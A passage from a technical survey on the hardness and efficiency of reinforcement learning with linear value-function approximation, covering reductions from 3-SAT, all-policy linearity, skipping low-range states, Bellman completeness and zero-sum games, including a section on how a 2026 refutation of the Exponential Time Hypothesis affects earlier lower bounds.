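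A learner with a simulator and unlimited computing power can find the solution with few queries. It repeatedly picks an assignment that satisfies every clause it has seen and queries the corresponding state. If the assignment is not the solution, the query returns a new clause. For a formula with 400 clauses, this takes at most 401 queries, but picking each assignment requires solving a satisfiability problem.

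The hardness depends on random rewards. Kane, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that Wen and Van Roy's algorithm would take time of order $dH$ if the rewards were deterministic too. Kane and his coauthors suggested in 2022 that further assumptions, such as a gap between the best and second-best actions, could make the problem tractable. In their MDP, all values are tiny near the end of an episode, so the gap is tiny there too.

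### From polynomial to exponential time

The theorem rules out polynomial-time algorithms but not ones that are only slightly slower. To prove stronger lower bounds, both papers assumed the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant $c > 0$, no randomised algorithm decides 3-SAT with $v$ variables in time $2^{cv}$. Under this hypothesis, the 2022 paper proved that learning takes more than $d^{O(\log d/\log\log d)}$ time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

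The reward after $H$ steps prevents a stronger bound. Its probability is about $d^{-r}$, so a learner that spends more than $d^r$ time starts to see rewards, which carry information about the solution. Making the reward shrink exponentially with $\ell + \delta$ would hide the solution better, but $V^*$ would then be exponential in the distance and no longer linear in a small number of features.

In 2023, Kane and colleagues solved this by dividing the episode into rounds. In each round the learner sees every variable once and may flip it. The final reward probability is a product with one factor per round, and each factor decreases with the number of flips in its round. A learner that knows the solution can correct all its errors within a single round, so only that round's factor depends on the solution, and a low-degree polynomial can express $V^*$. Later flips lower the reward probability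 slightly more than earlier ones, so the learner never gains by delaying a flip.

To prevent the learner from keeping the reward high by flipping nothing, the environment starts each round with violated clauses whose variables the learner has not yet seen in that round, and the learner has to flip one of the three variables in each clause. To ensure there are always enough such clauses, the construction uses formulas that either have a solution or have a fixed fraction of clauses violated under every assignment, with each variable occurring in a bounded number of clauses. The learner then has to make a number of flips proportional to $v$ in each round, and receives the reward after $H$ steps with probability at most $e^{-v}$.

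With $d$ and $H$ both of order $v^4$, up to logarithmic factors, the hypothesis implies that no algorithm finds a policy within 1/8 of the optimum in time

$$\exp\big(\tilde O(\min\{d^{1/4}, H^{1/4}\})\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. A second choice of parameters gives $\exp(\tilde O(\sqrt H))$, but needs a number of features that grows faster than any polynomial in $H$. The paper also gives an algorithm with running time $\exp(\tilde O(\min\{d, \sqrt H\}))$, so the second bound is nearly tight in $H$.

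### Linear values for some policies only

Learning with a simulator is efficient when every policy has a linear value function. *Bilinear Classes* and the reductions above concern only the optimal policy. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, by Karimi and Tan, covers the cases in between. It assumes that $Q^\pi$ is linear in $\phi$ for every policy $\pi$ in a given set $\Pi$, which need not contain the optimal policy. The goal is to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one in $\Pi$.

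The paper considers a learner with a simulator and two infinite sets of policies, both defined by a second known feature map $\phi'$ with $d'$ dimensions. The greedy set contains every policy that chooses the action with the largest $\langle \phi'(s,a), \theta'\rangle$ for some weights $\theta'$. The softmax set contains the softmax policies based on $\phi'$, which favour such actions without always choosing them.

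For the greedy set, finding a policy within $\varepsilon \le 0.05$ of the best is NP-hard, so no algorithm does it in time polynomial in $d$, $d'$ and $H$ unless P = NP. For the softmax set, learning takes time exponential in about $d^{1/3}$ if the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis holds.

Policy iteration, which works when all policies have linear values, can fail here. Because $\phi'$ defines $\Pi$, the policy that is greedy for the fitted function may not be in $\Pi$. Its values then need not be linear, so the next regression has no guarantee.

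### The hypothesis is false

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), presents a deterministic algorithm that an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input. A model at OpenAI found a similar result independently, which the company announced on 26 October in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Apart from a factor polynomial in the length of the formula, OpenAI's algorithm needs

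$$2^{O(\epsilon_n n)} \text{ steps for } n \text{ variables, where } \epsilon_n = \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}},$$

as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so the algorithm eventually beats $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$. A deterministic algorithm is also a randomised one that ignores its coin tosses, so the randomised hypothesis is false too.

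The proof checker Lean has verified both results. The version of OpenAI's result that it verified has $(\log\log n)^2$ in the exponent, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. These proofs measured time on an abstract machine. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) says that on 6 November the independent replicator Carlos Toledo reported further checks that extend both results to a model of an ordinary computer.

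The table lists what this changes for learning.

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time learner for linear $Q^*$ and $V^*$ (Kane and colleagues, 2022) | NP ≠ RP | stands |
| More than $d^{O(\log d/\log\log d)}$ time for the same problem (2022) | randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | premise false |
| Time exponential in $d^{1/4}$ and $H^{1/4}$, or in $\sqrt H$ (Kane and colleagues, 2023) | randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | premise false |
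| Learner with running time $\exp(\tilde O(\min\{d,\sqrt H\}))$ (2023) | none | stands |
| Linear values for greedy policies: NP-hard (Karimi and Tan) | P ≠ NP | stands |
| Linear values for softmax policies: time exponential in about $d^{1/3}$ (Karimi and Tan) | randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | premise false |
| Exponentially many queries for linear $Q^*$ alone | none | stands |

The new algorithm does not contradict the first row because its running time is far from polynomial. NP ≠ RP remains unproved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

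The lower bounds on data in the last row need no assumption about computation. Their proofs count the queries a learner must make before it sees any sign of a hidden action or vector, and a faster satisfiability algorithm wouldn't reduce that number. Since each query takes time, these bounds also rule out fast algorithms unconditionally, but only for problems with many actions in which at least one of the two functions is not linear at every state.

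The theorems in the three rows with a false premise no longer establish their conclusions, which may still be true. Fortnow says the same of the hypothesis's consequences in general. A learner fast enough to violate the 2022 bound would solve 3-SAT formulas with at most one solution in time $2^{O(v/\log v)}$, which is faster than the new algorithm. The 2023 reduction loses only logarithmic factors in the exponent. It would give the same exponential bounds if 3-SAT required time $2^{v/(\log v)^k}$ for some constant $k$, and the new algorithm is consistent with this for $k = 1$. That assumption is weaker than the old hypothesis, though the speed of the refutation is a reason to be less confident in it.

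The refutation also makes no difference at practical sizes. Szeider calculates from OpenAI's parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the version with the stated running time searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. This calculation doesn't cover Anthropic's algorithm. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new method will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind practical satisfiability solvers.

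### Linear equilibrium values in zero-sum games

All the computational lower bounds for MDPs also hold for zero-sum games, because an MDP is a zero-sum game in which the min-player's actions have no effect. The result that little data suffices carries over only in part.

In a zero-sum game, a candidate is consistent if $\langle \varphi(s),\theta_h\rangle$ is the minimax value of the matrix with entries $\langle \phi(s,a,b), w_h\rangle$. The max-player plays the minimax strategy $\mu$ of the most optimistic surviving candidate. Whatever the opponent does, the average of the candidate's $Q$-function under $\mu$ is at least its predicted state value, so the predicted value at the start exceeds the max-player's earnings by at most the sum of the residuals. The residuals are still linear in the $2d$ errors per step, so the number of failures is the same. If the opponent keeps its policy fixed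 during each batch, the max-player earns at least the equilibrium value, up to a small error, in all but polynomially many batches.

Such a policy need not be part of an approximate equilibrium, because the opponent may not have exploited its weaknesses. If the opponent always plays a best response, the guarantee yields a near-equilibrium strategy. But a learner that controls both players has to find that best response, in an MDP whose optimal values need not be linear. In the game with pennies behind a fork, for example, the equilibrium values are linear but the best-response values are not.

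## Exactly linear values for every policy: efficient learning without linear transitions

In all the hard problems with exactly linear optimal values, some other policy has nonlinear values. If the $Q$-function of *every* policy is exactly linear, a learner can estimate any policy's values by linear regression. With a simulator, this is enough to learn an MDP with polynomial data and computation time, whatever its transitions.

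### Evaluating one policy at a time

The policy iteration of Lattimore and colleagues does this by fitting a linear function to average returns from a small set of well-chosen state-action pairs. With a fixed horizon, the learner can improve its policy $\hat\pi$ one step at a time, starting from the last step. The averages estimate $Q_h^{\hat\pi}$, which is exactly linear here, so sampling noise is the only source of error. If every average is within $\beta$ of its mean, the earlier error bounds limit the total loss to $2H\beta\sqrt{2d}$.

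With $d = H = 10$ this is $89\beta$. Least-squares value iteration with only $Q^*$ linear can multiply the same sampling error by 129 million. The error grows less here because the fitted function affects earlier steps only through the actions it selects. A poor fit may make $\hat\pi$ slightly worse, but the next regression evaluates that policy correctly. The learner never needs the Bellman backup of its own estimate, so that backup need not be linear.

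A loss of at most $\varepsilon$ requires $\beta = \varepsilon/(2H\sqrt{2d})$, which takes about $dH^4/\varepsilon^2$ simulated episodes per pair. With about $d$ pairs at each of $H$ steps, and up to $H$ queries per episode, the total is of order $d^2H^6/\varepsilon^2$ queries, up to logarithmic factors. The 2022 algorithm of Weisz and colleagues for discounted problems has the same query bound with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $H$. Their lower bound of order $d^2/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ holds even for linear MDPs. With a simulator, the weaker assumption therefore adds no extra factor of $d$ to the number of queries.

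The running time of the 2022 algorithm grows with $d$ and the number of actions but not with the number of states. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) uses the same kind of simulator, which returns only to visited states, but allows nonlinear function classes. Their algorithm is efficient if the class contains every policy's state-value function and if, roughly, a single distribution over states covers the next states of all state-action pairs.

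The method works only if the learner can revisit the same pairs. Whenever the policy for later steps changes, the old returns no longer measure the new policy's value, so the learner has to simulate those pairs again. In online play with many states, it may never see the same state twice.

### States in which nothing is at stake

Online learning needs another idea. Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs*, found it by working out how far an MDP with all-policy linearity can be from a linear MDP. The earlier argument with two policies that differ in one state showed that transitions can be nonlinear only into states where the choice of action does not affect the value. Weisz and colleagues measure this with the range of a state, the largest difference that the choice of action can make under any policy:

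$$\text{range}(s) = \max_{\pi,\,a,\,a'} \big( Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a') \big).$$

In a three-step example, a traveller first chooses between two roads that share the feature vector $e_1$. The first road gives reward 0 and leads to a village, and the second gives reward 1 and leads to a forest. Every action in the village has features $e_2$ and reward 1, and every action in the forest has features $e_3$ and reward 0. Both places lead to a town, where the traveller can work, with features $e_4$ and reward 1, or rest, with zero features and reward 0.

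Under every policy, each road is worth 1 plus the value of the town, so all-policy linearity holds. The MDP is not linear, because the two roads have the same features but different rewards and different next states. The village and the forest both have range 0. If we skip them and add their rewards to those of the roads, each road has reward 1 and leads to the town, and the resulting two-step problem is a linear MDP.

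The same works in general, because a large range makes the transitions into a state linear. Let $f$ be any function of the next state with values between $-1$ and $1$. Suppose first that a single policy $\pi$ separates the actions in every next state $s'$, so that its best and worst actions there differ in value by $g(s') \ge \alpha$. Now take two policies that randomise between these two actions at $s'$ and follow $\pi$ afterwards. The first plays the better action with probability $p_+(s')$ and the second with probability $p_-(s')$, chosen so that

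$$p_+(s') - p_-(s') = \frac{\alpha f(s')}{g(s')}.$$

The right-hand side lies between $-1$ and $1$, so such probabilities exist. The values of the two policies then differ by $\alpha f(s')$ in every next state at once, and one step earlier their $Q$-functions differ by

$$Q_h^{+}(s,a) - Q_h^{-}(s,a) = \alpha\, \mathbb E\big[f(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

The left-hand side is a difference of two linear functions, so the expected value of $f$ is linear in $\phi(s,a)$. Its weights are the difference of the two policies' weights, divided by $\alpha$.

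One policy seldom separates the actions in every state. Weisz and colleagues show that $4d\log\log d + 16$ policies always suffice, or 50 for $d = 10$, if we accept separations smaller than the true range by a factor of up to $\sqrt{2d}$. We assign each state to the policy that separates its actions best, and the sum of the resulting linear functions gives the expected value of $f$. So if every state has range at least $\alpha$, the expected value of every bounded function is linear, and the MDP is linear.

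When some states have a range below $\alpha$, the learner can skip them by taking a fixed action, such as the first on its list, until it reaches a state with range at least $\alpha$. Skipping turns the problem into a linear MDP. It loses at most $\alpha$ per skipped state, or $H\alpha$ in total, so choosing $\alpha = \varepsilon/H$ limits the loss to $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the weights of the linear MDP larger, but the bounds on data depend only logarithmically on their size.

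### Learning what to skip

The learner does not know which states have a small range, and finding out directly would require the values of all policies. The algorithm of Weisz and colleagues, SkippyEleanor, guesses instead. A guess consists of the weight vectors of the 50 or so separating policies at each step, which determine an approximate range for every state. With $d = H = 10$, that is about 4,500 numbers. The algorithm repeats these steps:

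1. Among all guesses and value weights that fit the past data, choose the combination that promises the highest value at the starting state.
2. Play the corresponding policy, which takes the first action in the states to be skipped and the best-looking action elsewhere.
3. Compare the observed returns with the predictions. If they disagree too much, use the disagreement to narrow down the weights that any policy can have, discard the new data and go back to step 1.
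4. Stop if the data already cover the situations that the policy reaches. Otherwise keep the new data and go back to step 1.

The regression target for the value weights is the reward collected up to the next unskipped state plus the estimated value of that state. If the guess keeps a state that it should have skipped, this target may not be linear, and the comparison in step 3 detects the failure if it matters. Each detected failure reveals a direction in which the weights of all policies are small, which can happen only about $d$ times per step. If the guess skips too much, the targets remain linear but the policy may earn less. The choice in step 1 guards against this, because the correct guess is always available and its predicted value is nearly optimal.

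The guess may change later, so the data must be usable with any skipping rule. The learner therefore also plays versions of each policy that switch to the first action for the rest of the episode after one unskipped state, after two, and so on.

With high probability, SkippyEleanor finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy after at most

$$\tilde O\big(H^{11}d^7/\varepsilon^2\big)$$

steps of play. (The paper's abstract describes the dependence on $H$ and $d$ as polylogarithmic, but the theorem gives this polynomial.) Du and colleagues had left open whether any online algorithm could achieve a polynomial bound. With $d = H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about $10^{20}$ steps before logarithmic factors, so the theorem settles what is possible in principle and does not describe a practical method.

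The theorem still holds with small approximation errors, but only up to order $\varepsilon^2/(d^6H^8)$. In the same example that is about $10^{-16}$, far below the $1/\sqrt d$ level at which the binary tree becomes hard.

Step 1 takes the most computation because it searches over the weights for all steps at once. The guess determines the probability of skipping each state, and the regression targets contain products of these probabilities along the whole trajectory, so the problem is highly nonlinear. Weisz and colleagues considered replacing the joint search with the efficient step-by-step regressions of LSVI-UCB. This would still require optimising the guess, and the efficient approximations they tried had errors that multiply from step to step and so grow exponentially in $H$. They left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists and suggested that a reduction from a satisfiability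 problem might rule one out.

### Faster algorithms

*Sample and Oracle Efficient Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Linearly-Realizable Value Functions* (Mhammedi, 2025) moves the hard computation into a subroutine for cost-sensitive classification. The subroutine receives a list of situations with a cost for each action, and returns the decision rule in a given class that has the lowest total cost. The algorithm needs polynomially many episodes and subroutine calls. For fixed $d$ the subroutine is efficient, whereas earlier methods could take time exponential in $H$. For large $d$, however, Ke and colleagues point out that the subroutine could be NP-hard to implement in the worst case.

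Ke and colleagues avoid both the joint search and the subroutine when transitions are deterministic. Starting states and rewards may still be random, so the learner may never see a state twice. Their algorithm, Frozen Policy Iteration, solves the problem of outdated returns by making sure that the returns it keeps never go out of date. It calls an action covered in a state if $\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$, the quantity in the bonus of LSVI-UCB, is below a threshold. In the simpler version of the algorithm, each episode works as follows:

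1. In a state where some action is not covered, the learner takes such an action.
2. In a state where all actions are covered, it takes the action with the highest fitted value. The fit uses only the data from before the moment when the last of these actions became covered, so the choice in this state never changes again. This is the freezing that gives the algorithm its name.
3. After the episode, the learner finds the last step at which it took an uncovered action. It records that state and action with the total reward from there on, and discards the rest of the trajectory.

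After the recorded step, the episode passed only through frozen states. Since transitions are deterministic, every later policy follows the same path from the recorded state and action. The recorded return therefore remains a valid sample of the current policy's value throughout the algorithm, without resampling.

The learner may never explore some states on the optimal path, but this does little harm. Suppose the optimal path goes from a frozen state to a state with an uncovered action. No recorded return has passed through the second state, so changing the policy there leaves all the data valid and the prediction at the frozen state unchanged. That prediction is accurate for both the old policy and the new one, so the two policies must have nearly the same value at the frozen state. In effect, the algorithm ignores states of small range without identifying them.

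At most about $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes lose more than $\varepsilon$. A second version of the algorithm runs several accuracy thresholds side by side and explores only actions that look nearly optimal at the next coarser level. Over $K$ episodes, its regret is of order

$$\sqrt{d^2H^6K}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For $H = 1$ the rate is $d\sqrt K$, the best possible for one-step problems with linear rewards. Compared with the bound for LSVI-UCB in linear MDPs, $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$ and larger by a factor of $H$. The running time is polynomial in $d$, $H$, $K$ and the number of actions.

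Ke and colleagues tested the simpler version on two standard control tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and an inverted pendulum, using grid features with four tiles per dimension. Averaged over five runs, the algorithm performed better with freezing than without it. This supports the main idea, but the experiment was small and included no other baseline. To save memory, the implementation kept only the last 20 covariance matrices per step, so it froze policies only approximately. Grid features are also unlikely to make every policy's values exactly linear.

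The assumption of deterministic transitions still covers many simulated control tasks, where only the starting position is random. The analysis depends on this assumption. If the next state is random, one episode shows only one of the paths that can follow a recorded action, and other paths may lead through states that the algorithm has not frozen, where the policy can still change. Ke and colleagues list the extension to random transitions as an open problem, so no online algorithm with polynomial data and running time is known for the general case.

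### Learning from recorded trajectories

Skipping also helps when the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot explore. Suppose that every policy's values are linear and that no policy reaches any state-action pair with more than $C$ times its probability in the data. Foster and others proved in 2021 that if the data consist of separate transitions, the number needed for learning can still grow with the number of states. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, show that about $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ complete trajectories from one policy are enough.

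To skip a state, the learner must add up the rewards along the way and see where the path leads. A complete trajectory contains this information, but in a large state space, a collection of separate transitions will rarely contain both the step into a given state and the step out of it.

As in online play, the learner does not know which states to skip. It computes a $Q$-function for every guess for which the data give accurate estimates, and chooses the one with the highest value at the start. Each of these functions describes a policy that the learner could follow, so none has a higher value than the optimal policy, and the function for the correct guess has a value within $H\alpha$ of the optimum.

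This selection rule does not work for estimating the value of a given policy, because the largest estimate need not be the right one. In 2025, Tkachuk and colleagues instead used the data to estimate, for each guess, how much skipping changes the policy's value, and chose the guess with the smallest change. Their method requires knowing the policy that collected the data, and it needs about $C^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. Their analysis also reduces the number of trajectories needed to find a good policy to $C^3H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$. Neither algorithm is computationally efficient, because both must search a huge set of guesses.

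### Are linear transitions essential?

When every policy has linear values, a polynomial amount of data is enough for a single learner, whether it has a simulator, plays online or has complete trajectories with good coverage. Data-efficient learning therefore doesn't need linear transitions in these settings, although Xie and colleagues thought it likely that efficient algorithms would. Computationally efficient learning doesn't need them either with a simulator, or online when transitions are deterministic. It may still need them online when transitions are random.

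All-policy linearity still forces transitions to be linear wherever the choice of action matters, and the proof of the online result recovers the underlying linear MDP. The advantage of all-policy linearity over linear transitions is that features need not describe how the environment moves through states where the choice doesn't matter, such as the village and the forest. Linear $Q^*$ alone does not impose this structure, which is why the exponential lower bounds apply to it.

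### From one learner to two players

The online and offline theorems above are about MDPs. In a zero-sum game, the corresponding assumption is that $Q^{\mu,\nu}$ is linear in $\phi(s,a,b)$ for every pair of policies. Under this assumption, a learner with a simulator can find an approximate equilibrium from polynomially many queries, using the same backward method but solving a matrix game instead of taking a maximum. Efficient learning with a simulator therefore does not require linear transitions in games either.

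The skipping argument also carries over. We can treat the two players as a single agent that chooses the pair $(a,b)$. A deterministic policy of this agent is a pair of deterministic policies, so its $Q$-function is linear. No episode visits the same state at the same step twice, so following a random policy, correlated or not, amounts to drawing a deterministic one before the episode starts. Its $Q$-function is therefore an average of linear functions, which is also linear. The joint agent faces an MDP with all-policy linearity, and skipping the states in which the choice of actions matters little yields a linear Markov game. Since neither player can gain more than $\alpha$ in a skipped state, skipping adds at most $2H\alpha$ to the duality gap. If those states were known in advance, OMNI-VI could learn a near-equilibrium online in polynomial time, after relabelling the steps in a way that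 raises the number of features from $d$ to about $dH$.

Evaluating best responses is not an obstacle either, as long as the learner knows the policy it responds to. If the max-player's policy $\mu$ is fixed, the min-player faces an MDP with

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu_h(s)}\big[Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)\big] = \big\langle \mathbb E_{a\sim\mu_h(s)}[\phi(s,a,b)],\ w_h^{\mu,\nu}\big\rangle.$$

The averaged features are known and do not depend on $\nu$, so this MDP satisfies all-policy linearity too. The theorem of Weisz and colleagues then guarantees that the learner can find a near-best response from polynomially many steps of play, and so can check a proposed equilibrium. In the game with pennies behind a fork, linear equilibrium values alone were not enough for this check.

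Finding an equilibrium is harder than checking one. Learning best responses in turn does not work, because in matching pennies each player would keep switching sides. SkippyEleanor handles unknown ranges by choosing the guess with the highest estimated value, which makes sense for one player. In a game, the max-player's upper estimate and the min-player's lower estimate may lead them to choose different guesses. One player may then skip a state that the other keeps, but OMNI-VI relies on comparing both estimates in the same matrix game. An extension to games would have to make both players use the same guess or bound the duality gap another way.

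Frozen Policy Iteration has a more basic problem in games, even those with deterministic transitions. Its recorded returns stay valid because the path after a recorded action is unique. But equilibrium strategies are often mixed, so the same pair of actions can lead to many paths, some of them through states where the players' strategies can still change. In turn-based games with deterministic transitions, each player has an optimal deterministic strategy, so this problem disappears.

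An opponent outside the learner's control makes both methods harder to use. A return measures the value of one pair of policies, so it becomes outdated when the opponent changes strategy. OMNI-VI's one-step data stay valid because the reward and next state depend only on the current state and the players' actions. But one-step regression requires backups of the learner's own estimates to be linear, and all-policy linearity does not guarantee this until the learner knows which states to skip.

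## Linear functions closed under Bellman backups, in MDPs and in zero-sum games

One-step regression works whenever the Bellman backups of the learner's estimates are linear. If the estimates are always linear, linear Bellman completeness is enough, since it means that the backup of every linear function is linear.

The inherent Bellman error $\mathcal I$ measures how far an MDP is from completeness. For each $w$ whose predictions stay within the possible range of values, the error is the largest gap, over all states and actions, between its backup and the closest linear function. $\mathcal I$ is the largest such error over all $w$ and all steps, so completeness is the case $\mathcal I = 0$. The misspecification error $\delta$ concerns the value functions of policies, whereas $\mathcal I$ also covers linear functions that are not the value of any policy.

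### Errors that add up instead of multiplying

Consider least-squares value iteration with a simulator again, where $E_h$ is the largest error of $\hat Q_h$ compared with $Q_h^*$ and $\beta$ is the sampling error in the averaged targets. When only $Q^*$ is linear, errors can multiply from step to step. Closure prevents this. A wrong $\hat Q_{h+1}$ still gives wrong targets, but some linear function fits them to within $\mathcal I$. The regression therefore stays within $\mathcal I + (\mathcal I + \beta)\sqrt{2d}$ of the backup of $\hat Q_{h+1}$, and that backup is within $E_{h+1}$ of $Q_h^*$. Hence

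$$E_h \le E_{h+1} + \mathcal I + (\mathcal I+\beta)\sqrt{2d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_1 \le H\big(\mathcal I + (\mathcal I+\beta)\sqrt{2d}\big).$$

With $d = H = 10$, the total is at most $55\,\mathcal I + 45\beta$. So with a simulator, completeness is enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn with polynomial data and running time. Online play is harder because the learner must first reach the states it needs data from.

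### Why the usual bonus breaks closure

The LSVI-UCB bonus $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$ is not linear in $\phi$, so under completeness its backup need not be linear.

*Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* shows this with a single feature. In the starting state, two actions both have feature 1. One leads to state $x_0$, and the other leads to $x_1$ or $x_2$ with equal probability. All rewards are 0, and each of the later states offers two actions:

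| State | Features of the two actions | Value under weight $w$ | Largest $\lvert\phi\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | $1$ and $-1$ | $\lvert w\rvert$ | 1 |
| $x_1$ | $2$ and $0$ | $\max\{2w, 0\}$ | 2 |
| $x_2$ | $-2$ and $0$ | $\max\{-2w, 0\}$ | 2 |

The values at $x_1$ and $x_2$ average to $|w|$, the value at $x_0$. Both starting actions therefore have the same backup for every $w$, and completeness holds. With one unit of data, the bonus is proportional to $|\phi|$, so the backup of the bonus is 1 for one starting action and 2 for the other. The two actions have the same feature, so no linear function can match both backups.

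Clipping can also break closure under Bellman backups. LSVI-UCB caps its value estimates at $H$ so that bonuses from later steps don't inflate the estimates at earlier steps. Suppose $H = 2$ and there are two starting actions. The first has feature 1 and leads to a state whose actions have features $\pm 2$, and the second has feature 2 and leads to a state whose actions have features $\pm 4$. Under a weight $w$, these states have values $2|w|$ and $4|w|$, which are linear in the starting features. With $w = 1$, clipping at 2 gives both states the value 2, but a linear function must give the second action twice the value of the first.

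### One optimistic guess for the whole horizon

Zanette and colleagues avoid bonuses in their algorithm, ELEANOR, by keeping every estimate linear. The usual bonus is the result of an optimisation in each state separately, since

$$\max_{\|\xi\|_{\Lambda_h} \le \sqrt\alpha} \langle \phi(s,a), \xi\rangle = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \|\xi\|_{\Lambda_h}^2 = \xi^\top\Lambda_h\xi.$$

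Each state picks the shift $\xi$ of the weights that suits it best. ELEANOR uses one shift $\xi_h$ for all states at step $h$. Before each episode it solves

$$\max_{w,\,\xi}\ \max_a\langle\phi(s_1,a),w_1\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_h = \hat w_h(w_{h+1}) + \xi_h,\quad \|\xi_h\|_{\Lambda_h}\le\sqrt{\alpha}\ \text{ for every } h,$$

where $\hat w_h(w_{h+1})$ is the least-squares fit to targets computed from $w_{h+1}$. The predictions must also stay within the possible range of values. ELEANOR then plays the greedy policy for the resulting weights.

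This example shows why the algorithm has to choose all the weights together. From the start, an action with feature $+1$ leads to state A and an action with feature $-1$ leads to state B. Each of these states has one action, with feature $+1$ in A and $-1$ in B. The reward for that action is its feature times an unknown number $w^*$ between $-1$ and $1$. Completeness holds because the backup of the function with weight $w$ again has weight $w$. Optimism in each state separately would assign the value 1 to both A and B, but no single weight gives both values, since $w = 1$ makes B worth $-1$ and $w = -1$ makes A worth $-1$.

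A learner that works backwards from the last step cannot tell which of these shifts helps, because that depends on which states the earlier steps reach. In this example, both shifts give a predicted total of 1. If the learner chooses $w = 1$, goes to A and receives $-0.5$, it can infer that $w^* = -0.5$ and that B is worth 0.5.

ELEANOR underestimated B at $-1$, and in general it underestimates some states. This does not harm its regret, which depends only on the value at the start. As in the algorithm for linear $Q^*$ and $V^*$, the estimate there is at least the optimal value, up to an error of order $H\mathcal I$, and exceeds what the policy earns only by the regression errors along its path.

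With $d$ features per step and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret after $K$ episodes is of order

$$dH^2\sqrt K + H\sqrt d\,\mathcal I K,$$

up to logarithmic factors. If $\mathcal I = 0$, ELEANOR finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy from about $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, regardless of the number of actions. For linear MDPs, this regret bound is smaller than the $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ of LSVI-UCB by a factor of $\sqrt d$. The saving comes from the smaller set of possible estimates, because linear functions have no $d\times d$ bonus matrix for the noise bound to cover.

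Zanette and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for both terms, in a class of problems where the reward in one step can be as large as the total value. If $d = H = 10$ and $\mathcal I = 0.001$, the second term is about 0.03 per episode, so the factor $\sqrt d$ matters little unless $\mathcal I$ is much larger.

ELEANOR's weakness is that its optimisation problem is hard to solve. The fit $\hat w_h$ depends on $w_{h+1}$ through a maximum over actions at every state in the data, which makes the constraints nonconvex. The problem has a closed-form solution when there is a single step, but nobody has an efficient method for several steps. Zanette and colleagues suspected that global optimisation of this kind might be unavoidable.

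### A bonus that stays closed

For a small number of actions, a global search is avoidable. Golowich and Moitra's algorithm for few actions adds a bonus in each state, as LSVI-UCB does, but the bonus has a linear backup. Their starting point is that $\max_a\langle\phi(s,a),w\rangle$ has a linear backup for every $w$, so an average of such functions over random weights has one too:

$$F(s) = \mathbb E_{w\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)}\Big[\max_a\langle\phi(s,a),w\rangle\Big],$$

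where $\Sigma$ is large in directions with little data. In the table above, with $\Sigma = 1$, this bonus is about 0.8 in all three states, and both starting actions have the same backup. In general, $F(s)$ is at least a constant times the largest difference between the features of two actions in $s$, measured in the directions that $\Sigma$ emphasises. It is zero in a state with one action, where the learner has nothing to decide.

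The size of the bonus is a harder problem. It has to outweigh the regression error, but the regression targets contain the bonuses of all later steps. Each step would need a bonus larger than the sum of the later ones by a factor polynomial in $d$, so the first would be of order $d^{O(H)}$. Since clipping is not allowed, Golowich and Moitra imitate it with differences of maxima:

$$\max_a\langle\phi(s,a),u\rangle + \max_a\langle\phi(s,a),v\rangle - \max_a\langle\phi(s,a),u+v\rangle.$$

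Each of the three terms has a linear backup. Suppose there are two actions whose features differ by $\Delta$. If $\langle u,\Delta\rangle$ and $\langle v,\Delta\rangle$ have opposite signs, the expression equals the smaller of their absolute values; otherwise it is 0. If $u$ is a very long vector in an unexplored direction and $v$ is a short one in an explored direction, the bonus is large enough to encourage exploration but never exceeds $|\langle v,\Delta\rangle|$.

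With more actions, the right $u$ and $v$ differ from state to state, but the bonus must average over one fixed distribution to keep its backup linear. A random draw comes close to the right directions with a probability that shrinks exponentially in the number of actions $A$, because only the part of $u$ and $v$ in the span of the state's $A$ feature vectors matters. The algorithm compensates by scaling up the bonus. Its sample complexity and running time are both

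$$\Big(\frac{HdA}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{O(A)}.$$

This bound is polynomial for two actions, and it was the first such result for random transitions that did not assume that policies can reach every direction of feature space. But even if the constant in the exponent were 1, the bound for $d = H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would be 4 million with two actions and $10^{40}$ with ten. Golowich and Moitra know of no other problem in reinforcement learning where polynomial dependence on $A$ seems possible but a natural algorithm for two actions does not extend to more. They leave open whether a better algorithm can achieve polynomial dependence or a lower bound rules it out.

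### Deterministic transitions

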